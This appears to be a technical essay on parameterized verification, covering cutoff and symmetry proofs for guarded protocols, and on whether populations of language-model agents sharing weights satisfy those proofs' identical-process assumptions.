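# Do the identical-process assumptions of parameterized verification fit populations of learning AI agents?

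## What parameterized verification proves and what a population of AI agents is

Parameterized verification is a branch of computer science that proves properties of systems containing an unspecified number of interacting programs. The parameter is the number of programs, n, and a proof covers every value of n. The field developed around systems that run many copies of one short program concurrently, such as protocols that keep processor caches consistent, mutual exclusion algorithms, and multithreaded software. A group of AI agents built on a single language model partly resembles such a system, since every agent may run on the same trained network. How much of the theory applies to these agents depends on what "the same program" means for an agent.

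### Processes, templates and copies

In such a proof, a process is a set of states and the allowed steps between them. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (Jacobs and Sakr, 2017) gives the example of a protocol for data that several processes read and overwrite. Each process has five states: neutral, trying to read, reading, trying to write, and writing. A process may start reading only while no other process is writing, and it may start writing only while no other process is reading or writing. Such a condition on the states of other processes is called a guard.

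The states and guarded steps together form a process template. Formally, a template is a tuple (Q, init, Σ, δ), where Q is a finite set of states, init is the state in which every copy begins, Σ is a finite set of inputs from outside, and δ lists the allowed steps with their guards. A system of n processes consists of n copies of the template composed in parallel, and its state is the list (q₁, …, qₙ) of the copies' states. In the simplest scheme, interleaving, only one copy takes a step at a time. With five states per process, the readers and writers example has at most 5² = 25 joint states for two processes and 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, for ten.

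The model does not specify which copy moves next, or whether a neutral process will try to read or write. It is nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several next steps without specifying which one occurs or how likely each is. This differs from randomness because a random process usually takes a likely step, whereas a proof about a nondeterministic system has to cover every permitted choice, including the one an adversary would pick.

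The properties to prove fall into two classes. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens. For the shared data, it is that no process ever writes while another reads or writes:

∀ i ≠ j: G(¬(wᵢ ∧ wⱼ) ∧ ¬(wᵢ ∧ rⱼ))

Here wᵢ means that process i is writing, rⱼ that process j is reading, and G means "at every moment". A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens. In the example, every process that tries to read (trᵢ) or write (twᵢ) eventually does so, with F for "at some moment, now or later":

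∀ i: G((trᵢ → F rᵢ) ∧ (twᵢ → F wᵢ))

A finite run that ends with two simultaneous writers refutes the safety property, but no finite run refutes the liveness property, because the waiting process might still get its turn. Liveness proofs therefore usually need an assumption about scheduling. A common one is strong fairness, under which a process that has infinitely many chances to move eventually moves.

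### One answer for every n

For a fixed n, a computer can settle questions like these by model checking, which in its basic form searches all the joint states the system can reach. Esparza (2014) notes in *Keeping a Crowd Safe* that this brute-force method shows correctness only for finitely many values of n. The question in parameterized verification is whether the system satisfies the property for all n, which Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues call the parameterized model checking problem in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*.

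Checking n = 2, 3 and 4 may not be enough to trust the result for larger n, because adding a process can break a property that held before. The readers and writers are a first example. Suppose that a process can leave its reading or writing state only by returning to neutral, and that scheduling is strongly fair. With two processes, a waiting writer always gets to write eventually, because the other process must at some point stop reading or writing, and the data is free whenever it does. With three, two readers can keep overlapping, each starting again before the other finishes, so the data is never free and the writer can wait forever. Strong fairness does not prevent this, because it guarantees a turn only to processes that are able to move.

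Three processes are enough to expose that fault, but other faults need more. If each process adds one entry to a store with room for four, the store passes every test at n = 2, 3 and 4 and first overflows at n = 5. A larger store would pass more tests before failing.

There is also no general method for working out how far to test. Esparza sketches the reason with a row of n small finite-state processes, each acting as one cell of a Turing machine's tape. The row reaches an accepting state for some n exactly when the machine accepts its input. An algorithm for the parameterized question would therefore also decide whether the machine accepts, which no algorithm can do. The cells in this sketch must be able to identify their left and right neighbours, but Bloem and colleagues recount that Suzuki proved undecidability even for identical finite-state processes that pass a single value-carrying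 token around a one-way ring.

Positive results therefore depend on restrictions, especially on how processes communicate. Bloem and colleagues consider systems in which every process can communicate with every other. If one process can broadcast to all the rest at once, safety is decidable and liveness is not. If processes only synchronize in pairs, both are decidable, at least for properties of single runs. Even decidable problems can take too long to solve in practice. For broadcast, Esparza reports that the worst-case time grows faster than any primitive recursive function, and so faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Some restricted classes have a cutoff, a system size at which the result of checking one system holds for all larger ones. Other methods are approximate. *Counting Abstraction and Decidability for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* (Bozga, Iosif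 and colleagues, 2025) replaces a family of networks with a finite set of simpler models that over-approximate it, meaning that they allow everything the real networks can do and possibly more. If the simpler models never reach a bad state, neither do the networks.

Bloem and colleagues say the most important feature of their general framework is that the templates have a "fixed and finite local state space".

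### What a language-model agent consists of

Researchers were writing templates for "agents" before language models came into wide use. Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, model an unknown number of robots attacking a position that a robot cannon defends. In one variant, a blast always hits at least one robot at the targeted location but may miss the others, so the defence works against a single attacker but can fail against two that arrive together. An attacker's state consists of its location, one of four, and whether the cannon has destroyed it. The template therefore needs at most eight combinations and fits in a small diagram.

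An agent built on a language model has more parts. The central part is the weights, the numbers that training produced. They define a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and returns a continuation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook-style work, stresses that this function has no persistent state. Anything an agent carries over from one call to the next must be stored elsewhere.

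The rest of the agent supplies that storage and connects the model to the world. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code and configuration that is not the model itself. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools the model can use; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. In each pass through the loop, the harness assembles a text and the model continues it. If the continuation includes a request for a tool, such as a web search or a command on a computer, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next pass.

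That text has to fit in the context window, the limited stretch of tokens that the model can take into account at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* writes the limit as a budget:

C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

C is the size of the window, S is the system prompt (the standing instructions that set out the agent's role), M is material from memory, T is the tool descriptions, H is the conversation history, and R is space reserved for the reply. H keeps growing while C stays the same, so the software must keep shortening or dropping older material. The memory store is outside the window. It may be a folder of text files or a database, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and it influences the model only when some of its contents enter the window.

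### What copies share

Two agents with the same weights can differ in all the other parts. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run several sessions as a team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the members by default run on the model that the lead session is using when it starts them. They load the same project instructions and connect to the same tool servers. But each has its own context window and starts from a prompt that the lead wrote for it, without the lead's conversation history. Each also has a name, which the others can use to send it messages. The team is therefore not an anonymous crowd in Esparza's terms, because a message to one member is not interchangeable with a message to another.

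Agents created from the same definition can still differ. Claude Code also has subagents, helpers that work within one session, and users can define a type of subagent in a file. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* warns that a subagent can get different tools from the same definition depending on whether it runs in the foreground or the background. The file may also give the subagent a lasting memory directory. If it does, the software copies the start of a memory file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into the system prompt. A subagent that starts on Friday may therefore have different instructions from one that started on Monday, even though the weights and the definition file are unchanged.

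### The level at which agents are identical

Whether agents count as copies depends on how much detail the description includes. The members of a Claude Code team coordinate through a shared list of tasks, each of which is pending, in progress or completed. A member that has finished one task can claim another, and a file lock prevents two members from claiming the same task at the same time. A description that covers only how members use the list could give them all one template with three states, idle, claiming and working. The members are identical at that level, and it is a safety property, much like the one for writers, that no two members ever hold the same task.

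The same template does worse on liveness. Anthropic lists as a known limitation that members sometimes fail to mark tasks as completed, which blocks dependent tasks. Adding the assumption that a working member eventually marks its task as completed would therefore keep the template small but make it false. A description that included each member's full context and memory could be true, but it would be far too large to search, and no two members would be likely to match for long.

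The question is at what level of description the agents are identical, and whether that description is both small enough to check and true of the real agents. One existing approach, AgentVerify, treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle inside a finite-state machine defined by the coordinating software, according to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026). The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found two studies of multi-agent verification that met its criteria. Both model the agents as a single thread of execution, which leaves out the interleaving that causes faults like the starving writer.

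The proofs assume that processes are identical and finite-state, and that their template stays fixed while they run. Each assumption is doubtful for language-model agents, some more than others. There are three partial remedies. One replaces each agent with a small nondeterministic template that allows everything the agent might do. Another adds a protocol gate, which is software outside the model that permits only the actions that are legal at the current point in the protocol. The third lets agents differ and gives each an assume-guarantee contract, which specifies what the agent guarantees if its surroundings behave as assumed.

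## How cutoff and symmetry proofs rely on identical processes

A cutoff reduces infinitely many checks to one. To prove that a number c is a cutoff, one has to show that any violation in a larger system also appears in the system with c processes, and vice versa. Most proofs do this by building a new run in which one process takes steps that a different process took in the original run. This is always possible if the two processes are copies of one template, but it can fail if they are not.

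### Guarded protocols

In a guarded protocol, such as the readers and writers described earlier, processes influence each other only through guards on each other's states. *Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2000) proved that two broad classes of these protocols have cutoffs. A process in such a protocol can test whether others are in a given state, but not which ones. Bloem and colleagues call this anonymous querying.

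The standard system, written A‖Bⁿ, has one copy of a template A and n copies of a template B. A might be a server or a coordinator. It can also be a trivial process that does nothing, which leaves a plain population of n copies of B. The number of states in B is ∣B∣. A guard is a set g of states, and there are two ways to read it when a process p wants to move:

- "some" guard: at least one process other than p is in a state in g
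- "every" guard: all processes other than p are in states in g

Researchers call these disjunctive and conjunctive guards. A "some" guard suits a handover, such as a rule that an agent may merge a draft if some other agent is reviewing. An "every" guard suits a lock, such as a rule that an agent may edit if every other agent is outside the editing state. For "every" guards, Emerson and Kahlon require g to include the initial state, so a process that has not yet started never blocks another.

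Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015), in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*, define a cutoff for a property Φ as a number c such that

∀ n ≥ c: (A‖Bⁿ ⊨ Φ ⇔ A‖Bᶜ ⊨ Φ)

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Emerson and Kahlon's own definition is slightly different, since it calls for checking all sizes up to c and not just c itself.

The properties are claims about any k distinct copies of B. Mutual exclusion compares two processes, so k = 2. The claim that every waiting process eventually gets its turn concerns one process at a time, so k = 1. The claims may use "always" and "eventually" but not "at the next step". Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) explain in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* that a formula with a next-step operator can be used to count the processes in the system, which makes the general problem undecidable. For "every" guards,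 Emerson and Kahlon (2003) showed in *Model Checking Guarded Protocols* that adding this operator alone makes a decidable problem undecidable.

### The two lemmas behind a cutoff

A claim about all runs fails exactly when some run violates it, so the proofs concentrate on single runs. Let E h mean that at least one run has the behaviour h, for example that two agents edit at once. A cutoff then follows from two lemmas:

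Monotonicity: if A‖Bⁿ ⊨ E h, then A‖Bⁿ⁺¹ ⊨ E h

Bounding: if A‖Bⁿ ⊨ E h for some n ≥ c, then A‖Bᶜ ⊨ E h

Monotonicity carries a violation up to larger systems, and bounding carries it down to the cutoff.

The simplest proof of monotonicity takes the run with n copies and adds another copy that stays in its initial state forever. A "some" guard that was true remains true because the original copies are in the same states as before. An "every" guard that was true also remains true because it includes the initial state. All the original steps are therefore still legal.

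Under unconditional fairness, every process must move infinitely often, so a newcomer cannot stay idle. With "some" guards, it can instead copy each step of an existing process, which already requires the two to have the same template. With "every" guards, copying can fail, because while one agent is editing under a lock, its copy cannot be editing too.

Bounding is easier with "every" guards. The proof starts with a large run that shows the behaviour and deletes all processes except A and the k processes that the claim is about. Deleting a process cannot make an "every" guard false, so the remaining processes can still take all their steps. The proof may need to keep one more process, because the run must continue forever even if A and the k chosen processes all stop. This gives a cutoff of k + 1, whatever the size of the template.

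No process copies another in this deletion argument, so it would also work if all the processes were different. But with "some" guards, deleting a process can remove the only one that made a guard true, so the proof has to replace that process.

### Flooding

Suppose agents share a template with four states: idle, drafting, reviewing and merged. An idle agent may start drafting or reviewing. An agent that is reviewing or has merged may return to idle. The only guard is on the step from drafting to merged, which requires some other agent to be reviewing. In a run with 100 agents, agent 1 starts drafting at step 10 and merges at step 50. Agent 57 is the first to review, from step 20 to step 45. Agent 83 starts reviewing at step 46 and is still reviewing at step 50, which allows agent 1 to merge.

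The bounding lemma requires a run with only a few agents in which agent 1 does exactly the same. It is hard to choose which of the other 99 to keep, because a long run may contain thousands of guarded steps, each depending on a different agent. Emerson and Kahlon's construction, which Außerlechner and colleagues call flooding, avoids the choice. For each state q that any copy of B visits, the construction finds the first visitor, Bᵢ, and the moment m(q) when it arrives. It then adds one process with the run

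(steps of Bᵢ up to moment m(q)), q, q, q, …

In the example, one new process copies agent 57 up to step 20 and then stays in the reviewing state forever. At step 50, it satisfies the guard in place of agent 83. Every other guard is satisfied the same way, because if some process was in state q at a given moment of the large run, the flooding process for q is also in q at that moment of the small run.

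The small run needs k processes for the claim, at most ∣B∣ flooding processes, and one process that moves forever. The cutoff is therefore ∣B∣ + k + 1, which in the example is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 for a claim about one agent. It would still be 6 if the original number were a million instead of 100.

Several processes in the result may copy the same original and so move at the same moment, but interleaving allows only one process to move at a time. The proof therefore puts these moves one after another and removes moments at which no process moves. This changes how long a process stays in a state but not the order of its states, so it does not affect whether the claims hold, because they contain no next-step operator.

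Flooding relies on identical processes when the new process follows agent 57's path. The new process must start in the same state as agent 57, have the same steps available, and affect other agents in the same way when it is in reviewing. If only agent 57 had permission to review, it would have to wait there itself. That might work for one state. But if the template also had a testing state that only agent 57 could enter, and other agents' steps depended on someone being there, agent 57 could not wait in both states at once. With identical processes, the proof can have several copies follow agent 57's path, each stopping at a different point.

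Identical processes can behave differently, because a nondeterministic template allows several choices in the same state. The proof requires only that the copy could have done what the original did. Außerlechner and colleagues also let processes receive inputs from their environment, and they can give each copy whatever inputs it needs when they construct the small run. So two AI agents with different prompts could still be copies, as long as the template treats each prompt as one of finitely many inputs and either agent could have received the other's prompt.

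If the guards are "some" guards and the claim is about every run of a single process, Emerson and Kahlon can check the claim for every system size without checking a population. They first work out which states are reachable in a system of any size, starting from the initial state and repeatedly adding states that a process can enter by a step whose guard mentions a state already on the list. They then delete the unreachable states, along with any steps that depend only on them, and treat the remaining guards as always true, because another copy could always be waiting in the state that a guard requires. The claim holds at every size exactly when it holds for one process of this simplified template. The calculation takes time quadratic in the size of the templates.

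### Fairness and deadlock

A flooding process that waits forever is not fair, and a flooding process in the wrong place can release one that was supposed to be stuck. Außerlechner and colleagues therefore needed new constructions for fair runs and for deadlocks. A global deadlock is a state in which no process can move, while in a local deadlock one process is stuck forever as others carry on. Their cutoffs are:

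| Guards | Claims about k processes, no fairness | Deadlock, no fairness | Claims about k processes, unconditional fairness | Deadlock, strong fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" | ∣B∣ + k + 1 | 2∣B∣ − 1 | 2∣B∣ + k − 1 | 2∣B∣ − 1 |
| "Every" | k + 1 | 2∣B∣ − 2 (a) | k + 1 (b) | 2∣B∣ − 2 (a, b) |

(a) Each guard excludes only one state. (b) Every process that moves infinitely often also returns to its initial state infinitely often.

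All but one of these numbers are tight, meaning that no smaller cutoff works for every template of the given size. The exception is deadlock with "some" guards and no fairness, for which the paper proves only that the cutoff must grow linearly with ∣B∣. The proof that ∣B∣ + k + 1 is tight uses a system in which A can advance only if each of B's states has a process in it.

The fair construction for "some" guards handles each state q according to whether processes in the large run visit it finitely or infinitely often. If the visits are finite, a flooding process waits in q until the last visitor leaves and then follows that visitor out. If they are infinite, the small run uses two processes. One waits in q while the other goes round a loop back to q, and then they swap. In the worst case this takes two processes for each state. Jacobs and Sakr explain that the total can be reduced by one,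 because the k processes in the claim must themselves visit at least one state infinitely often.

This construction assumes more than flooding does. A process may enter q by copying one agent and leave it by copying another. This works only if the state includes everything about a process's past that affects what it can do later. If two agents are both "idle" but one remembers an earlier task that changes what it can do next, then for the proof, they are not in the same state. The loops must also remain available forever, so the template cannot change during the run.

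With "every" guards, deleting a process may free one that was stuck. To preserve a global deadlock, the small run therefore keeps up to two processes in each state other than the initial one, which accounts for the 2∣B∣ − 2. Two may be necessary because a process can be blocked by another in its own state.

Local deadlocks are harder to handle if a guard excludes several states, because different processes can take turns blocking. This happens to the starving writer in the earlier example, because at least one of the two overlapping readers is always reading. Jacobs and Sakr constructed a template that has a local deadlock with nine processes but not with eight, and larger versions that need 13 and 19. They conclude that a cutoff for local deadlock under general "every" guards must grow at least quadratically with the number of states. In many other cases, they get smaller cutoffs by counting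 guards instead of states.

### Symmetry

Mutual exclusion is a claim about every pair of agents, and 100 agents form 9,900 ordered pairs. Symmetry reduces these to one.

Let f(i, j) be a claim about agents i and j, and suppose that some run violates f(5, 9). Exchange the labels so that agent 5 becomes agent 1 and agent 9 becomes agent 2, and vice versa. The initial state of the system is unchanged, because all copies start in the same state. Every step is still legal, because the agents have the same steps available and a guard depends only on which states the other agents are in. The relabelled run is therefore a possible run of the same system, and it violates f(1, 2). This gives

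(for all i ≠ j: f(i, j)) ⇔ f(1, 2)

Kouvaros and Lomuscio use the same reduction for claims about what agents know. One example is the claim that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is inside a goal region. Checking one pair of robots is enough to verify this claim.

The equivalence fails if even one agent is different. For example, if agent 9 has a tool that writes to a shared repository without taking the lock, agents 1 and 9 might edit at the same time even if agents 1 and 2 never do. A correct check of f(1, 2) would then give no information about agent 9.

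Symmetry can also fail when agents share a template but can tell each other apart. A guard such as "agent 9 is idle" changes its meaning when agents 9 and 2 trade places. In *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) found that a similar distinction matters for processes that pass a token round a network. If processes cannot choose a direction, a claim about k of them has a cutoff of 2k on a one-way ring and k + 1 on a network in which everyone is connected. If processes can choose where to send the token and from which direction to accept it, parameterized model checking is undecidable even for claims about one process on a two-way ring. Some networks keep a weaker, local symmetry, which assume-guarantee contracts can use.

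### A repository under a lock

The lemmas and the symmetry argument can all be applied to a small example. Any number of agents share a code repository, and each agent is idle, trying or editing. The allowed steps are:

- idle → trying, at any time
- trying → editing, if every other agent is idle or trying
- editing → idle, at any time

This is the template that Emerson and Kahlon used to illustrate mutual exclusion, with different names for the states. It has only an "every" guard, and the guard includes the initial state, idle. The safety claim is that no two agents ever edit at the same time:

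∀ i ≠ j: G ¬(editingᵢ ∧ editingⱼ)

By symmetry, it is enough to consider agents 1 and 2. The claim is about k = 2 processes, so the cutoff is k + 1 = 3. The only remaining step is to search a system with three copies, which has 3³ = 27 combinations of states.

| Agents editing | Combinations | Reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2³ = 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 × 2² = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

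The search starts with all three agents idle and finds 20 reachable combinations, connected by 48 steps. None of these combinations has two editors, so mutual exclusion holds for three agents and for every larger number. It also holds for two, because by monotonicity a violation with two agents would have appeared with three.

The small search covers large populations because two agents that reach the bad state in a large system would also reach it on their own. Suppose agents 1 and 2 were both editing at some point in a system of 1,000 agents. Whenever either one started editing, no other agent was editing, and that would still be true with the other 998 removed from the run.

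Two copies would be enough here. Any violation of mutual exclusion occurs after finitely many steps, and Emerson and Kahlon proved that finite runs don't require the third process. With two copies, eight of the nine combinations are reachable, all except the one with two editors. The general cutoff of 3 also covers claims about infinite runs, in which some process must keep moving.

The liveness claim for the same template is that every agent that tries to edit eventually does so:

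∀ i: G(tryingᵢ → F editingᵢ)

Without fairness this is false, since the scheduler can keep choosing agent 2 and never choose agent 1. But assuming that every agent moves infinitely often would exclude runs in which an agent gets stuck, so they would no longer count as counterexamples. Außerlechner and colleagues therefore first check that strong fairness rules out local deadlocks, and only then assume that every agent keeps moving.

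For the lock, the cutoff is 2∣B∣ − 2 = 4 for the deadlock check and 2 for the claim itself. A system with four copies has 81 combinations of states, of which 48 are reachable, and it has no local deadlock under strong fairness. An editing agent can always return to idle, so it eventually does, which leaves nobody editing and allows any waiting agent to start. Because this keeps happening, a waiting agent gets infinitely many chances to start and eventually takes one.

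That argument assumes that an editing agent eventually releases the lock. In the model this follows from fairness, because the step back to idle is always available. A real agent might crash or abandon its task while holding the lock, much as members of a Claude Code team sometimes fail to mark their tasks as completed. This would invalidate the liveness result but not the safety result.

### The return to the initial state

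For liveness with "every" guards, the proof of the monotonicity lemma requires processes to keep returning to their initial state. Suppose four agents use the repository in a fair run, and the proof has to add a fifth. The fifth agent cannot stay idle forever, because the run has to be fair. It cannot mimic agent 4 either, because the two would have to edit at the same time.

Außerlechner and colleagues divide one history between the two agents. Agent 5 stays idle while agent 4 goes from idle through trying and editing back to idle. Then agent 4 stays idle while agent 5 does what agent 4 did next in the original run. They swap again each time the active one becomes idle. Both agents move infinitely often, and the others are in the same situation as before. Dividing an agent's history changes that agent's behaviour, so it has to be an agent that the claim is not about, and the argument must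 start with at least k + 1 processes.

In the lock template the condition holds automatically, because the only loop passes through idle. The paper's more general justification is that "every" guards model shared resources, and whoever takes a resource should eventually release it. But the swap also requires an agent that is idle after a hundred tasks to have exactly the same options as one that has just started, because agent 5 may take over after agent 4 has completed a hundred tasks. An agent that carries over notes from earlier tasks may satisfy the condition for the lock but not for the rest of its state.

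### Several templates, mixed guards and claims about everyone

Processes don't all have to share one template. Emerson and Kahlon allow a fixed list of templates U₁, …, U_d with any number of copies of each, such as m readers and n writers. The proof shrinks one class at a time, treating the other classes together as one large process A and applying the bounding lemma to the remaining class, with template B. This works because the bound depends on the size of B but not on the size of A. For claims about one or two processes, ∣Uᵢ∣ + 2 copies of each template are enough with either type of guard. For three templates with ten states each, that is 36 processes and up to 10³⁶ joint states, so the check is finite but not always practical.

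Symmetry then holds only within each class. A claim about two agents has to be checked for one pair within each class and one pair across every two classes, so three templates require six pairs if the order within a pair does not matter. Außerlechner and colleagues report that their cutoffs extend to several templates in the same way, except for the deadlock cutoffs that require each guard to exclude only one state.

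The list of templates must be finite and known before the check. An agent with special permissions can be included if its template is on the list. But if every new agent had its own template, the number of classes would grow with the number of agents, and each class would have only one member. There would be no spare copies to remove and no other process to repeat a given agent's steps.

Mixing the two types of guard is a more serious obstacle. Suppose that an agent may edit only if no other agent is editing and some other agent is reviewing. Flooding would keep one process permanently in reviewing, but it would also keep one permanently in editing, which would block all the others. Deleting processes would remove the block but might also remove the only reviewer. According to Bloem and colleagues, protocols with both types of guard can simulate a machine with two counters, so no algorithm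 can decide the parameterized question for all of them.

A particular protocol with mixed guards may still have a proof, and some restricted classes have a general method. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) presents a model that includes both guarded and broadcast protocols, and gives conditions under which it remains decidable whether the system can reach a given state. Jacobs and Sakr also extend the results for "some" guards to steps that require several such guards at once, such as one other agent reviewing and one testing.

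Finally, some claims about a population cannot be expressed as claims about k agents at a time. One example is the claim that all agents are eventually idle at the same moment, F(∀ i: idleᵢ), because no fixed number of representatives can stand for all the agents that must be idle at once. Jacobs and Sakr prove a cutoff of ∣B∣ for such claims in systems with "some" guards and leave the case of "every" guards open.

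The assumptions enter the proofs at the following steps:

| Assumption | Proof step that uses it |
|---|---|
| All processes in a class have the same template | Flooding and mimicry, in which one process takes another's steps, and symmetry, in which two processes trade places |
| All copies start in the same state | Copying another process's run from the beginning, and relabelling processes without changing the initial state of the system |
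| Guards depend on states and not on identities | Replacing one process with another to satisfy a guard, and relabelling |
| The template has finitely many states | Flooding with one process per state, which makes the cutoff finite |
| The current state determines which steps are possible | Fair runs, in which a process enters a state by copying one process and leaves by copying another |
| The template does not change during a run | Fair runs, in which processes repeat the same loops forever |
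| Any copy could receive any other copy's inputs | Copying a run that depended on particular inputs |
| The initial state never blocks another process | Adding an idle process under "every" guards |
| Processes keep returning to the initial state | Adding a process to a fair run under "every" guards, by letting two processes share one history |
| The protocol uses only one type of guard | Bounding, by flooding for "some" guards and by deletion for "every" guards |
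| Claims do not mention the next step | Putting simultaneous moves in sequence and removing pauses |
| The list of templates is finite and known in advance | Shrinking one class of processes at a time |

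## Whether agents with the same weights are copies of one process

The cutoff and symmetry proofs require all processes in a class to have the same template. Agents that run on one language model share its weights, but after an hour of work they have different conversations in their context windows and different notes in memory. They still count as copies if those differences are part of their states, but not if the differences change which steps an agent can take from a given state.

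### Context and memory as state

Suppose that a developer freezes a model's weights and runs many agents on it with the same harness and the same tools. Whatever distinguishes one agent from another is then data: the text x in its context window and the contents m of its memory. The pair (x, m) is the agent's state. Each pass through the loop takes the agent to a new state (x′, m′), and a tool may supply a result r from outside along the way. The allowed steps are

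δ = {((x, m), r, (x′, m′)) : the model and harness can turn (x, m) and r into (x′, m′)}

Nothing in δ refers to a particular agent. If agent 5 had agent 9's context and memory, it could do exactly what agent 9 can do. The two agents differ only in which state of their shared template they are in, like a reading process and a writing process in the readers and writers protocol. The agents' template has far more than five states, but its size is a separate problem.

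The proofs also require all copies to start in the same state, which agents with different system prompts do not. The solution is to add a state, new, in which an agent has no prompt yet, and to let its first step pick any prompt p from a finite list:

new → (p, empty memory)

A proof about this template covers every way of assigning prompts to agents, including giving them all the same prompt. This extra coverage does no harm for a property like mutual exclusion under a lock, which should hold whatever the prompts are.

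Adding an initial state where each agent picks its prompt can cause problems for proving liveness with "every" guards. The known results there require processes to keep returning to their initial state, and an agent that returns to this new one may pick a different prompt the next time. This suits a pool of workers that get a fresh prompt for each task. But if agents keep one role permanently, the proof has to cover role changes that never happen, and it may fail because of them.

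An experiment at Anthropic came close to a population of copies. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions. According to course slides from UT Austin, each agent worked in its own container on its own clone of a shared repository. To claim a task, an agent pushed a file named after the task, with its own name inside. It removed the file after merging its work. One small template describes how all 16 agents claim tasks, as with the task list of a Claude Code team, and timing determines which agent gets which task.

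### Different outputs from the same input

Two agents with the same weights can take different next steps from the same state, even at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always picks the model's most likely token. In a test reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let it generate 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

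The completions differed because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is most likely. When the lab switched to routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, a program for running language models.

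A nondeterministic template can cover this variation by listing every continuation possible at any batch size. But the result rules out modelling an agent as a fixed function of its text, even at temperature 0. Agents that share a server may also influence each other in a way that no guard represents, because one agent's output can depend on how many others are using the server at the same time.

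Two agents that start in the same state can therefore diverge within a sentence, and because each keeps reading its own earlier text, they may never return to the same state. Some early verification methods could not handle this. In *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio report that their earlier technique forced all agents to evolve in the same way whenever they synchronized with their environment, which made it useless for agents that shared a template but behaved differently.

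They removed this limit by distinguishing three kinds of action: those an agent takes alone, those the environment takes with all the agents at once, and those the environment takes with exactly one agent. The last kind lets one agent move on while the others stay where they are. In their example, any number of trains share a tunnel, and the environment is a controller that operates the traffic lights. A train and the controller take the "enter" step together, which puts the train in the tunnel and turns the light from green to red. The train and the controller also take the "exit" step together, which turns the light back to green. The train can then approach the tunnel again by itself.

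Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove a cutoff of max(2, m) for claims about m agents, under one condition. Roughly, the environment must allow a shared action whenever an agent can reach that action by private steps. In the train example, this guarantees that the light is green again before a different train can enter. Trains that the claim does not mention can then be removed from a run without leaving the controller in the wrong state. They verified that a train in the tunnel always knows that no other train is inside. The check used the system with two trains, which has eight states, and took under 0.1 seconds. Checking 60 trains directly took 1,317 seconds, and checking 80 did not finish within an hour.

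### Tools and model versions

The argument that histories are only states fails when agents have different steps available. Suppose agent 9 has a tool for deploying code and agent 1 does not. Agent 1 might write a request for the tool, but its harness has nothing to run, so no context or memory can give it the step from working to deployed.

Agents with different tools installed can still be copies of one process. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that install the tools they need. These agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects AI agents to messaging apps. If every agent can install every tool on a finite list, each agent's set of installed tools is part of its state, and the agents remain copies. But if an administrator reserves the deployment tool for agent 9, that agent needs its own template.

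Two versions of a model are different functions, so they too can allow different steps from the same text. We can either give each version its own template, or merge all the versions into one large template and let an agent pick its version in the new state, as it picks its prompt. Separate templates usually leave fewer joint states to search. Take ten versions with four states each, "some" guards, and a claim about one agent. The merged template has 41 states, including new, and a cutoff of 41 + 1 + 1 = 43, which gives up to 41⁴³ or about 10⁶⁹ joint states. With separate templates, six copies of each are enough, which makes 60 processes but only 4⁶⁰ or about 10³⁶ joint states. A direct search is infeasible either way, so a proof would need a description coarse enough that most versions share it.

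### Names and reputations

Agents with one template may still not be interchangeable if the others can tell them apart. Emerson and Sistla (1996), in *Symmetry and Model Checking*, define symmetry in a way that allows for names. When two processes trade places, their numbers trade places everywhere, including in shared variables. Suppose that process 1 is in state N, process 2 in T and process 3 in C, and that a shared variable gives process 1 the next turn. Exchanging processes 1 and 2 gives

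(N₁, T₂, C₃, turn = 1) ↦ (T₁, N₂, C₃, turn = 2)

The system is symmetric if every such exchange turns allowed steps into allowed steps. The claim to be proved must have the same symmetry.

*Exploiting Symmetry* (McMillan, 1998), a tutorial for the model checker SMV, gives rules that guarantee this for a program. The program may test whether two names are equal but do nothing else with them, and it may not contain any particular name. "Reply to whoever sent this message" obeys the rules. "Send the draft to Alice" breaks them because it contains a name, and "the agent with the lower number goes first" breaks them because it puts names in order.

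SMV can enforce these rules because it can read the program, but no such check exists for a language model. Names enter the context window as tokens, like all other text, and the model may produce different text after "Alice" than after "agent 2". Even if the harness treats all names alike, the agents' behaviour may not be symmetric.

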